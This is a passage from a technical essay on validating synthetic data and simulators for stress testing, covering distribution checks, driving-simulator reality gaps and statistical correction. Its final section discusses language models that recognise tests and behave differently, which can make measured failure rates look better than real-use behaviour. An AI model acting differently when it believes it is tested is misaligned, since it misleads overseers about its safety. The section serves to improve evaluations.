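where $F(x)$ is the share of records with a value of at most $x$. This check is good at finding shifted averages, wrong units and missing categories, but it is weak in the tails. If losses above a million make up 1% of the real records and none of the synthetic ones, this adds a gap of only 0.01. With 1,000 records of each kind, the usual test reacts only to gaps above about 0.06.

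The check also doesn't measure how variables vary together. Suppose a robotaxi company has 10,000 hourly records of help requests and absent operators, and both exceed their 99th percentiles in 29 of those hours. If a tester makes synthetic data by shuffling the column of absences, each column still contains exactly the same values, so $D$ is zero for both. But the two extremes now coincide in about one hour instead of 29.

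Comparing correlations would expose the shuffling, but it can't distinguish the Gaussian copula from the t copula in the earlier example. Both have a correlation parameter of 0.5, so Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.5) = \frac{1}{3}$$

for both, although the extremes coincide in about 13 hours out of 10,000 under the first and 29 under the second. A tester has to count the joint extremes to notice. If the true rates were equal and the hours independent, a split as uneven as 29 to 13 would occur only about 2% of the time. With 1,000 hours the counts would be about 3 and 1, which is too few to show anything.

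Images can have similar problems. A mammogram usually includes two views of the same breast, which have to match each other. In *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), a non-expert judged the two views consistent in 94% of 500 synthetic pairs. But the overlap between the outlines of the two views was distributed differently in synthetic pairs than in 2,500 real pairs, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. The study measured overlap with both IoU and the Dice coefficient, but the two results are not independent evidence, because Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$ for any one pair.

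### Scores for whole sets of images

Comparing images pixel by pixel isn't practical, so researchers often use a summary score. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) passes real and synthetic images through a network trained on ImageNet and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of its outputs:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right).$$

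The subscripts stand for real and synthetic, and a lower score means a closer match.

*Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examined two sets of synthetic mammograms with FIDs of 22 and 43, both within the range of 10 to 50 that other studies report for such images. Some of the images still had visible artifacts, and neither set matched the distribution of breast area in real patients. Both contained breast shapes larger than any in the patient data.

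FID can't detect a wrong tail if the means and covariances are right. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (Tam and Engelhardt, 2025) proposes a score based on characteristic functions, $\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$, which determine a whole distribution and not only its mean and covariance. The score can therefore detect differences that FID misses, but it still needs enough real images from the tail.

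### A classifier that separates real from synthetic

Testers can also train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones and measure its accuracy on records that it has not seen. With equal numbers of both, an accuracy near 50% means that this classifier found no useful difference. The best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

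This check can find differences in combinations that nobody thought to compare, but it is much worse at finding missing rare events. Suppose a synthetic set matches the real data except that it lacks an event found in 0.1% of real records. TV is then 0.001, so even the best possible classifier is right only 50.05% of the time, and it would take about four million test records to distinguish that from guessing. Counting the event directly would be far easier, since 10,000 real records would contain about ten cases and the synthetic ones none. If testers can't name the missing event, they could at least train the classifier only on extreme records.

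A classifier may distinguish synthetic pictures from real ones with high accuracy by using a faint pixel pattern that has no effect on the system under test. Testers should therefore find out which difference the classifier uses before they reject the data.

The same problem arises in particle physics, where generative models increasingly replace expensive simulations of collisions. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, compares the problem to checking that a flight simulator is accurate in turbulence as well as in clear skies.

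### Realism and coverage

Researchers often report two measures, because a single score can't distinguish synthetic records that are unrealistic from ones that are merely too similar to each other. *Precision* is the share of synthetic records that lie close to real ones, and *recall* is the share of real records that lie close to synthetic ones. A generator that produces 10,000 near-copies of one real foggy street has a precision of about 100% and a recall close to zero.

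*Parameters, Properties, and Process* (2023) generated synthetic microscope images of manufactured materials and found that they varied too little for one type of sample and too much for another.

In a stress test, poor coverage is usually more dangerous than poor realism, because it hides failures, while poor realism tends to produce false alarms that someone can investigate. The tester should compare synthetic data with real data from the same conditions. For example, synthetic pictures of dense fog should be compared with real pictures of dense fog, because they should look unlike most other real pictures. The tester should also check for copied training records, because a generator that copies them would score very well on both realism and coverage without adding anything.

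### Expert review

Experts can notice errors that a score doesn't capture, such as a rib that ends in the wrong place, but less reliably than one might expect. According to *Alarming New Study* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, half real and half AI-generated. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% noticed the AI-generated images. Once told, they distinguished real from synthetic images with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and years of experience made no difference.

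How a tester asks experts to review images strongly affects whether they spot the synthetic ones. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists recognised most of the synthetic images they had previously missed when they saw each one next to a real image. A good review should therefore tell the experts that some images are synthetic and show them pairs of real and synthetic images. According to the study, similarity measures also don't validate whether an image shows a disease correctly.

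*Spot the difference*, from Washington University in St. Louis, measures realism using human experts and a theoretical *ideal observer*, which uses all the statistical information in an image. No human or classifier can outperform the ideal observer, but calculating its performance requires knowing the image distributions, and testers working with real scans rarely know them.

Experts who look at one image at a time also can't judge whether the dataset covers enough different cases or shows them at realistic frequencies, so they would pass a thousand perfect images of the same tumour. Despite these limits, human review seems worth doing more often. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images and found that 101 reported an automated quality check but only 50 included human readers.

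### A topological test for medical images

In November 2026, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* described a tool for deciding whether AI-generated images can substitute for patient data in clinical trials. Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues at three other universities developed it, with support from a programme that includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patient trials of new imaging devices may take years, and the FDA is exploring whether synthetic data could reduce that to months.

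Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the tool combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as separate pieces and holes. The team tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patient data across different radiation doses. The article refers to how breast cancer "responds" to these doses, but it probably means the X-ray dose used for imaging, which affects image noise. It doesn't report how closely the synthetic mammograms matched the real data or how often the tool would miss a flawed set, so it is not yet evidence that the tool is reliable.

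To compare images topologically, a tester generally starts with a brightness threshold above the brightest pixel and gradually lowers it, keeping all pixels above the threshold. If two spots have brightness 200 and 180 on tissue of brightness 60, the first appears at 200, the second appears at 180, and they merge at 60. The second spot gets the entry (180, 60), and the 120-level difference suggests a real structure. A speck of noise only 5 levels brighter than its surroundings merges with them after 5 levels. Rings of bright pixels get similar entries for the holes they enclose. The list of all entries is a *persistence diagram*.

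To compare two sets of images, the tester can measure the distance between their average diagrams, then shuffle the labels "real" and "synthetic" many times and measure it again each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester treats the sets as different.

A dataset that passes such a test may still be wrong. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) measured how often a test of this type detects the obvious difference between a group of shapes with one loop and a group with two. The test detected it in 44.6% of trials with 20 shapes per group and in 82.8% with 50. *Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) also reports that small samples limit its topological method, although the method sometimes led to different conclusions from common overall scores.

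Even with larger samples, topological summaries can't tell some different models apart. *On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* gives examples. In the example with two spots, moving one of them to another part of the same even tissue leaves the persistence diagram unchanged, though the spot's location could matter to a doctor. The method is therefore best used alongside the other checks. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes another statistical tool for comparing synthetic medical images with real ones.

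Whatever the measure, it is better to test for similarity directly. The tester first decides how large a difference is acceptable, then accepts the data only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. A small sample gives a wide interval, so the data fail, whereas they would pass an ordinary test for differences.

### Validating a simulator in parts and as a whole

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and distinguishes two ways it can mislead testers. It creates *false confidence* when the simulator is too benign, and *false alarms* when the simulator reports failures that don't occur in reality.

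Even a small error in one part can cause either. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s on a wet road where it can really brake at 5 m/s², but the simulator uses 5.5 m/s². The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{400}{10} = 40 \text{ m in reality}, \qquad \frac{400}{11} \approx 36 \text{ m in the simulator}.$$

If an obstacle is 38 m away, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits it at about 16 km/h.

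Testers can check such parts separately. To check vehicle dynamics, they brake a real car on a wet track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. To check sensors, they place targets at known distances in measured rain and compare real lidar readings with simulated ones. To check other road users, they compare the speeds and gaps in simulated traffic with those in recordings. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test setup into six components: the scenario, other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software.

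A simulator can be unrealistic even if each part is valid on its own, because one stressor can change several parts at once. For example, suppose a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic needs to see approaching cars at least five seconds before they reach it. In dry weather its sensors see 120 m and other cars drive at 20 m/s, which gives it six seconds. In rain the sensors see only 80 m, but other drivers slow down to 15 m/s, so it still has 5.3 seconds. If the tester applies rain to the sensors but keeps the dry-weather drivers, the car has only four seconds and the test produces a false alarm.

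Adjusting both parts for rain may still not be enough. Spray from trucks could reduce the view to 60 m and leave the car only four seconds. Neither a sensor test on an empty track nor a study of how fast people drive in rain would include that spray. The simulator would then show 5.3 seconds and create false confidence, even though both parts passed their own tests.

Testers therefore also need to validate the whole simulator by recreating a real drive in it and comparing what the car does in both. This has the opposite weakness, since errors can cancel out. A simulator in which sensors detect objects only up to 64 m away in rain and other cars drive at only 12 m/s also gives about 5.3 seconds. The agreement would probably disappear on a different road.

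Only 61 of the 235 studies report measures from more than one of four groups: sensor or perception accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even reporting several groups doesn't show which discrepancy between simulation and reality changed a test's verdict. They also warn that real content, such as recorded traffic, doesn't by itself make a simulator valid. The most useful evidence for a combined stress test would compare real and simulated results under the combined condition, such as drives in rain with trucks nearby.

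### Official credibility frameworks

Regulators that accept simulated evidence usually want to know how the developer established its credibility. The UN's New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the developer's safety work and monitoring of vehicles in use. Its guidelines assess a simulator on what it can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it is fit for purpose. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, includes a similar assessment for developers who rely on virtual tests.

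In medicine, the V&V 40 standard (2018) from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) scales the evidence to the risk. The developer first states the question that the model should help answer and the *context of use*, meaning exactly what role the model has in answering it. The risk then depends on two things:

- *model influence*, or how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence
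- *decision consequence*, or how much harm a wrong decision could do.

A simulation needs little validation if it only helps engineers choose which of two sensors to try first, but a lot if it replaces a crash test or a clinical trial. The FDA's 2023 guidance on simulation in medical device submissions builds on this approach, but it covers models based on physical or other mechanistic principles, not purely data-driven ones, so it gives little direct guidance on AI-generated mammograms.

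Scaling evidence to risk is sensible, but it requires the most validation for simulations of harmful tail events, which are the hardest to validate. If nobody has real data on a city-wide blackout, for example, the decision relies almost entirely on the simulation, and a wrong decision could be very harmful.

### Checking events that have hardly ever occurred

The difficulty is easy to quantify. Suppose a tester wants to confirm that two shocks coincide about as often in the synthetic data as in reality, to within 20% and with 95% confidence. Even if the generator is exactly right and produces unlimited data, this takes about

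$$\left(\frac{1.96}{\ln 1.2}\right)^2 \approx 116$$

real coincidences. If they occur once in 10,000 hours, the tester needs more than 130 years of records. Anyone who had that many real cases would have little need for synthetic ones.

*Holding out past extremes* is a partial answer. The tester builds the generator or simulator without the worst recorded event, then checks whether it can reproduce that event, as in the experiment that removed major cyclones from a weather model's training data. This can reveal a serious flaw, but one event is weak evidence of how often such events happen. One severe blackout in 50 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 9 years to one in 2,000 years. The held-out event is also likely to be milder than the ones the tester worries about most.

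*Physical tests of parts* can create conditions more severe than any in the records. Engineers can spray a sensor with more water than any recorded storm, or run a drill in which half of the remote operators lose their connection. These tests produce real data on extreme conditions, so they are probably the best check available for many parts. However, they miss effects that arise between parts, such as the spray from trucks. *Vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, in which a real car reacts to partly or fully virtual surroundings, captures some of these effects, but only if they arise between real components or someone has programmed them into the virtual ones.

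Finally, the developer can *state the limits of use*, such as that the simulator matched reality in rain of up to 30 mm an hour with traffic at up to 20 m/s. Results outside those limits can still suggest weaknesses to investigate, but nobody should use them to calculate a failure rate. The limits should refer to combinations of stressors that someone has checked. Giving a separate range for each of ten stressors implies $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations in which every stressor is at one end of its range, and the real data may not include any case with all ten at their most severe.

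## Whether synthetic results predict real performance

Artificial fog can match real fog in every respect a tester has checked and still give misleading results, because the system under test may react to something the tester didn't check. *Predictive validity* is how well results on a synthetic test predict results in the real setting. Measuring it requires running the same systems in both settings and comparing their behavior, which takes more work than comparing the synthetic data with real data.

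### Measures of predictive validity

The simplest measure is the average error in predicted performance. If $m$ systems have accuracies $\hat a_i$ on the synthetic test and $a_i$ in reality, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\hat a_i - a_i\right|.$$

A tester who only wants to choose between systems needs agreement in ranking instead. Kendall's $\tau$ counts the pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

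$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A synthetic test can rank systems correctly but predict their accuracy poorly, or the reverse. Suppose three classifiers have real accuracies of 84%, 85% and 86%. A synthetic test that scores them 74%, 75% and 76% is off by 10 points but ranks them perfectly ($\tau = 1$). One that scores them 86%, 85% and 84% is off by 1.3 points on average but reverses the order ($\tau = -1$).

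When each run ends in a pass or a failure, the tester can run the same scenarios in both settings and count the outcomes. Here is an invented example with 100 scenarios:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 9 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 81 |

Of the 15 simulated failures, 6 (40%) also occur in reality. Of the 10 real failures, the simulation misses 4 (40%). The two settings agree on 87 of the 100 scenarios, but a simulator that never reported a failure would agree with reality on 90.

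To find missed failures, the tester has to do real runs of scenarios that the system passed in simulation, as well as those it failed. In this example, about 20 real runs of passed scenarios would turn up one missed failure. Repeating only the simulated failures would cover the ones engineers may have to fix, but it would fill in only the top row.

### Corrupted pictures and new photographs

One of the first large comparisons of synthetic and real test conditions for image classifiers had a discouraging result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as added noise, blur and fog. Others used unmodified pictures from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure.

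A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, whether or not it is robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*,

$$e(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new test that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy on the old one. For ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The open question was whether synthetic tests could identify the classifiers that did better or worse than this trend.

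In tests of image classifiers, synthetic results mostly did not predict real performance. Among classifiers with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and so explained only about 6% of its variation. For *adversarial examples*, pictures with tiny changes calculated to mislead a classifier, the correlation was −0.05.

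This shows that an average over many corruptions doesn't measure a general ability to cope with change. Artificial fog may still be a good guide to real fog, because ImageNetV2 wasn't designed to contain fog. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were more closely related to performance on new datasets. But training classifiers on brightness changes or blur didn't improve their performance on those datasets much, so a test that predicts well across existing systems may stop predicting well once developers train for it.

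However, classifiers trained on adversarial examples exceeded the trend by 5 to 7 points on average when tested on small changes between neighbouring video frames, though the ResNet-50 versions were less accurate on average than an ordinary ResNet-50. One method, which trains classifiers on heavily altered pictures, exceeded the trend by 11 points on artistic renditions of objects, such as paintings and sculptures. All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the numbers may differ for current ones, which are usually trained on far more data.

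### X-rays from another scanner

A synthetic test may predict better if it imitates one specific real change. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, did this for chest X-rays and mammograms. They trained a generative model on the assumption that the type of scanner and the patient's recorded sex each affect an X-ray's appearance but not each other. The model encodes an X-ray as numbers meant to capture everything that scanner and sex don't explain, such as the patient's anatomy. It then switches the scanner type, for example from Philips to IDC, and decodes the same numbers into a new image. The new image should show how the same patient would have looked on the other scanner, so the original diagnosis still applies.

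For the X-rays, the team trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using images from patients of only one sex or from only one scanner. They trained three types of network (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision Transformer) three times each per group. They then compared the change in performance on the altered images with the change on real images from the other group, matched for age and the share of pneumonia cases. For the mammograms, the classifiers rated breast density and were trained on images from one scanner and tested on three others. As a baseline, the team also applied five ordinary alterations, such as more contrast or blur, each at one fixed strength.

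The table shows how well the predicted changes in performance matched the real ones. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points are to a straight line. The "ordinary" columns give the best result among the five alterations.

| Change | $r$, generated | $r$, ordinary | $\tau$, generated | $\tau$, ordinary | Direction right, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
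| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

The generated images clearly did better, but the scanner result is weaker than an $r$ of 0.93 suggests. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the generated images predicted the right direction for all 18 classifiers. If every classifier followed this pattern, the method correctly ordered all 81 pairs, out of 153, in which one classifier was tested on Philips images and the other on IDC images. Even if it ordered the other 72 pairs at random, $\tau$ would be about 81/153 = 0.53, and the actual value was slightly lower. So the method probably predicted which change of scanner would lower performance, but not which classifier's performance would fall most. A hospital choosing between classifiers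 would want the second prediction.

Stammel and colleagues also tested combined changes, which few studies do. They trained classifiers on one sex and one scanner, and tested them on the other sex and the other scanner. In all four combinations, the generated images predicted performance with the lowest average error, between 0.003 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best ordinary alteration was off by 0.011 to 0.083. The generated images also ranked the classifiers better, with an overall $\tau$ of 0.83. Even if every comparison between classifiers facing different combinations was right, $\tau$ among classifiers facing the same combination must be at least about 0.25. The results don't show whether scanner and sex interact, because the team didn't report how these classifiers did under each change alone.

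In the mammogram results, the generated images predicted the right direction of change but must have captured only a small part of the real drop in performance. On the Senograph 2000D scanner, their predictions were off by 0.031 on average, nearly as much as those from the ordinary alterations, which suggested hardly any change and were off by 0.033 to 0.040.

The comparison is also somewhat unequal because the generator trained on images from all the groups, including those the classifiers hadn't seen, whereas the ordinary alterations used no information about the target scanner. Like 3S Testing, which required a few features of the British cancer patients, this method requires information from the place where the system will work. It doesn't require diagnoses, so it could help a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few labels. It can't help with a scanner that nobody has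 used yet, because there are no images to train on.

### Driving failures in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving scenarios in four ways, using a small-scale car on indoor tracks:

- In the *software-only* test, both the car and its surroundings were simulated.
- In the *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, the real car drove, but its driving system received only simulated sensor data.
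- In the *mixed-reality* test, the real car drove with its real camera and lidar data, into which the simulator inserted virtual objects.
- In the *real* test, the car had to avoid real obstacles.

The tests covered two driving systems: an end-to-end neural network that had learned to steer from real camera images, and a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar, planned a path around them and followed it. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road.

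| Scenario | System | Real | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy obstacles | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and after a turn | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and after a turn | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
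| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The car failed in 5 of 29 software-only runs and 7 of 29 real runs. Although the totals were similar, every simulated failure was a false alarm, and the simulator missed every condition in which the real car failed. Mixed reality had the same number of failures as reality in all six rows.

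The main cause was perception, since the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests both used the real car and differed only in what the driving system sensed. In runs with obstacles near a turn, the end-to-end network left the road every time with simulated images and never with real ones. It had been trained only on real images, so the simulated ones were probably unfamiliar to it. The problem was reversed in the unfamiliar room, where the real background was new to the network. The simulation largely hid this change, and the car passed with simulated images.

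For the modular system, the team confirmed the cause by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then succeeded in all eight runs, compared with four of eight when it had to detect the obstacles itself. The simulated car succeeded either way, because its virtual lidar made detection too easy.

The simulator also got the car's movements wrong. For example, it made left turns too tight, with a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real 1.79 m. Vehicle-in-the-loop runs remove this error by using the real car, but the end-to-end network still failed all five runs near a turn. For these scenarios, improving the sensor data would have been more worthwhile than improving the model of the car.

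Counting failures can also exaggerate agreement with real-world tests. The vehicle-in-the-loop test matched two of the modular system's four failures by count, but the car hit a different obstacle and left the road in a different place than in reality. An engineer investigating those runs might have fixed the wrong problem. In mixed reality, the car hit the same obstacle as in reality but left the road in slightly different places.

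The samples are small, and four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. An indoor car whose lidar reaches 5 m also may not behave like a full-size car on a road. Mixed reality is less convenient than software because it needs a real car, a track and precise tracking, and it can't run thousands of scenarios overnight. It suits stressors that a program can insert as objects, such as a pedestrian. Simulating fog or rain would require changing the entire sensor signal, which again raises the question of whether the simulated part is accurate.

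Comparisons like this one are still uncommon. In the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 of the 235 studies (56%) compared simulation with reality directly, but the real data often came from recordings. Only 50 (21%) included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware and used real scenes, sensors and vehicle control as the reference. Just eight reported how often runs passed or how often a human had to take over, and 188 released no code, data or other material. The review calls for shared sets of paired runs, with the full table of passes and failures and with routine scenarios separated from those near the limit. It also notes that evidence of agreement can become outdated, because retraining the driving system or replacing a sensor model may change which errors in the simulator matter.

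### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

If simulated and real results are related, a few real runs can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a tester runs $n$ scenarios both in reality, with results $F_i$, and in simulation, with results $G_i$. The tester also simulates $k$ further scenarios of the same kind, with results $G'_j$. The corrected estimate of average real performance is

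$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i).$$

The first term is the simulated average and the second is the simulator's average error. This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, in which a model's predictions take the place of the simulated results.

For example, suppose a car fails in 12% of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The tester then runs 100 other scenarios both in simulation and in reality. The car fails in both versions of 13 scenarios, only in the real version of 5, and only in the simulated version of 2. Its failure rate is therefore 18% in reality and 15% in simulation, so the tester adds the 3-point difference to the original 12% and gets a corrected estimate of 15%. The real runs alone would give an estimate of 18%, but those 100 scenarios were evidently a bit harder than average, since the car also failed more often in their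 simulated versions than in the original 1,000. Combining the real and simulated runs reduces the standard error from 3.8 points to 2.8, which would take about 185 real runs without simulation.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Its variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

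where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25% and 0.1 removes only 1%. What matters is the correlation and not whether the simulator is right on average, because the paired runs remove any constant error.

In one test, the team estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives, simulated versions of them and 781 further simulations. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, and matching that with real drives alone would have taken 807 of them. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, but the simulator was reconstructing drives made by the same driving software. The correlation would probably be lower for new software that leaves the recorded route, or for scenes with added fog.

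For a four-legged robot, by contrast, simulation predicted real performance poorly. The team measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 real and 600 simulated trials, and the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07. Using the simulations reduced the variance of the performance estimate by only 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but this used up 50 of the real trials, and the variance still fell by only about 6%. Luo and colleagues write that getting such a reduction without simulation would take 38% more real tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to only about 6% more tests. The 38% figure also seems to leave out the trials used to train the model.

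### Using synthetic data in a pass-or-fail decision

Sometimes the question isn't how often a system fails but whether the failure rate is below a limit. In Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, the tester applies the same statistical test three times:

- to the real data, with a strict limit $\alpha$ on the risk of a false conclusion
- to the real data again, with a looser limit $\alpha + \varepsilon$
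- to the real and synthetic data together, with the strict limit.

The tester accepts the claim if the real data pass the strict test, or if they pass the looser test and the pooled data pass the strict one. The risk of wrongly accepting the claim never exceeds $\alpha + \varepsilon$, however bad the synthetic data are, and it can approach $\alpha$ if the synthetic data closely match reality.

Suppose a company wants to show that its car fails in fewer than 10% of runs, and it tests this claim at two significance levels, a strict 5% and a looser 10%. It has 25 real runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen with probability $0.9^{25} \approx 7\%$, so the real data pass the looser test but not the strict one. If the car also failed in only 50 of 1,000 simulated runs, the real and simulated data together easily pass the strict test, and the company can accept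 the claim.

With 20 real runs, the probability would be 12%, and no amount of synthetic data would help. The strict test needs 29 real runs without a failure and the looser one needs 22, so even perfect simulation saves at most seven runs. A company that tolerates a 10% risk could use the looser test instead, which would accept the claim at least as often. Compared with that test, good synthetic data would bring the risk closer to 5%.

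### Why this doesn't work for events nobody has observed

Both methods learn about the simulator's errors from real data. They can't correct errors in conditions that the real data don't include.

Suppose a car fails in 60% of real drives that combine fog with a faulty sensor, but in only 10% of simulated ones. If the combination occurs on one trip in 10,000, a tester who runs 100 trips both on the road and in simulation has about a 1% chance of including it. The average correction to the simulated results would almost certainly come only from ordinary trips, where the simulator may be excellent. The estimated failure rate for fog with a faulty sensor would stay near 10%, however many simulations the tester added.

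The pass-or-fail method has the same limit. The strict test needs about 3 million real runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million, and the looser test still needs 2.3 million. Luo and colleagues also state that their method estimates average performance, and they leave measures of tail risk to future work.

If testers can create the combination safely, a small number of real runs is enough to reveal an error this large. In 30 drives through artificial fog on a closed track with one sensor disabled, the car would fail about 18 times, while the simulator would predict three failures. The tester could then correct the simulator's prediction for that combination, but most combinations will never get 30 real drives.

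### Language models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, even if the test includes the right stressors. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

If a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests, the failure rate that a tester measures is

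$$(1-a)\,p + a\,q,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate when the model takes the situation to be real and $q$ is the rate when it recognises a test. Suppose $p$ is 10% and $q$ is zero. Raising $a$ from 2% to 20.6% would lower the measured rate from 9.8% to 7.9%. The developer might think that training had made the model a fifth safer, although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed at all. The error can also go the other way, if a model takes risks in a test because it assumes that nothing real is at stake.

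Models may be especially likely to recognise combined stress tests as tests. A contradictory instruction or a broken tool is common enough in ordinary work, but a task with both, plus a missing file and a threatening deadline, may look staged. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results could hide a real interaction between stressors or show a false one. Suppose a model never fails without stressors, fails 10% of the time in real use under either of two stressors, and fails 20% of the time under both, so the effects add up. If it recognises 10% of the tests with one stressor and half of the tests with both, and never fails a test it recognises, the measured rates are 9%, 9% and 10%, and the stressors appear to weaken each other.

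Deleting the runs in which a model mentions being tested doesn't fully remove the effect of test recognition. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the remaining runs may be easier or harder than the deleted ones. Varying the cues while keeping the stressors fixed is more informative. For example, testers can replace obviously invented names and files with realistic ones. If the failure rate changes, the original test was partly measuring recognition, but an unchanged rate doesn't rule this out, because the model may be reacting to a cue that the tester didn't change.

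The most direct check is to compare test results with records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. If contradictory instructions make an agent fail in 8% of tests and 8% of real tasks, the model's ability to recognize tests is probably not distorting that result much. Developers can make this comparison for common stressors, and perhaps for some pairs, if they can reliably identify failures in the records. The records may contain no cases of rare combinations.
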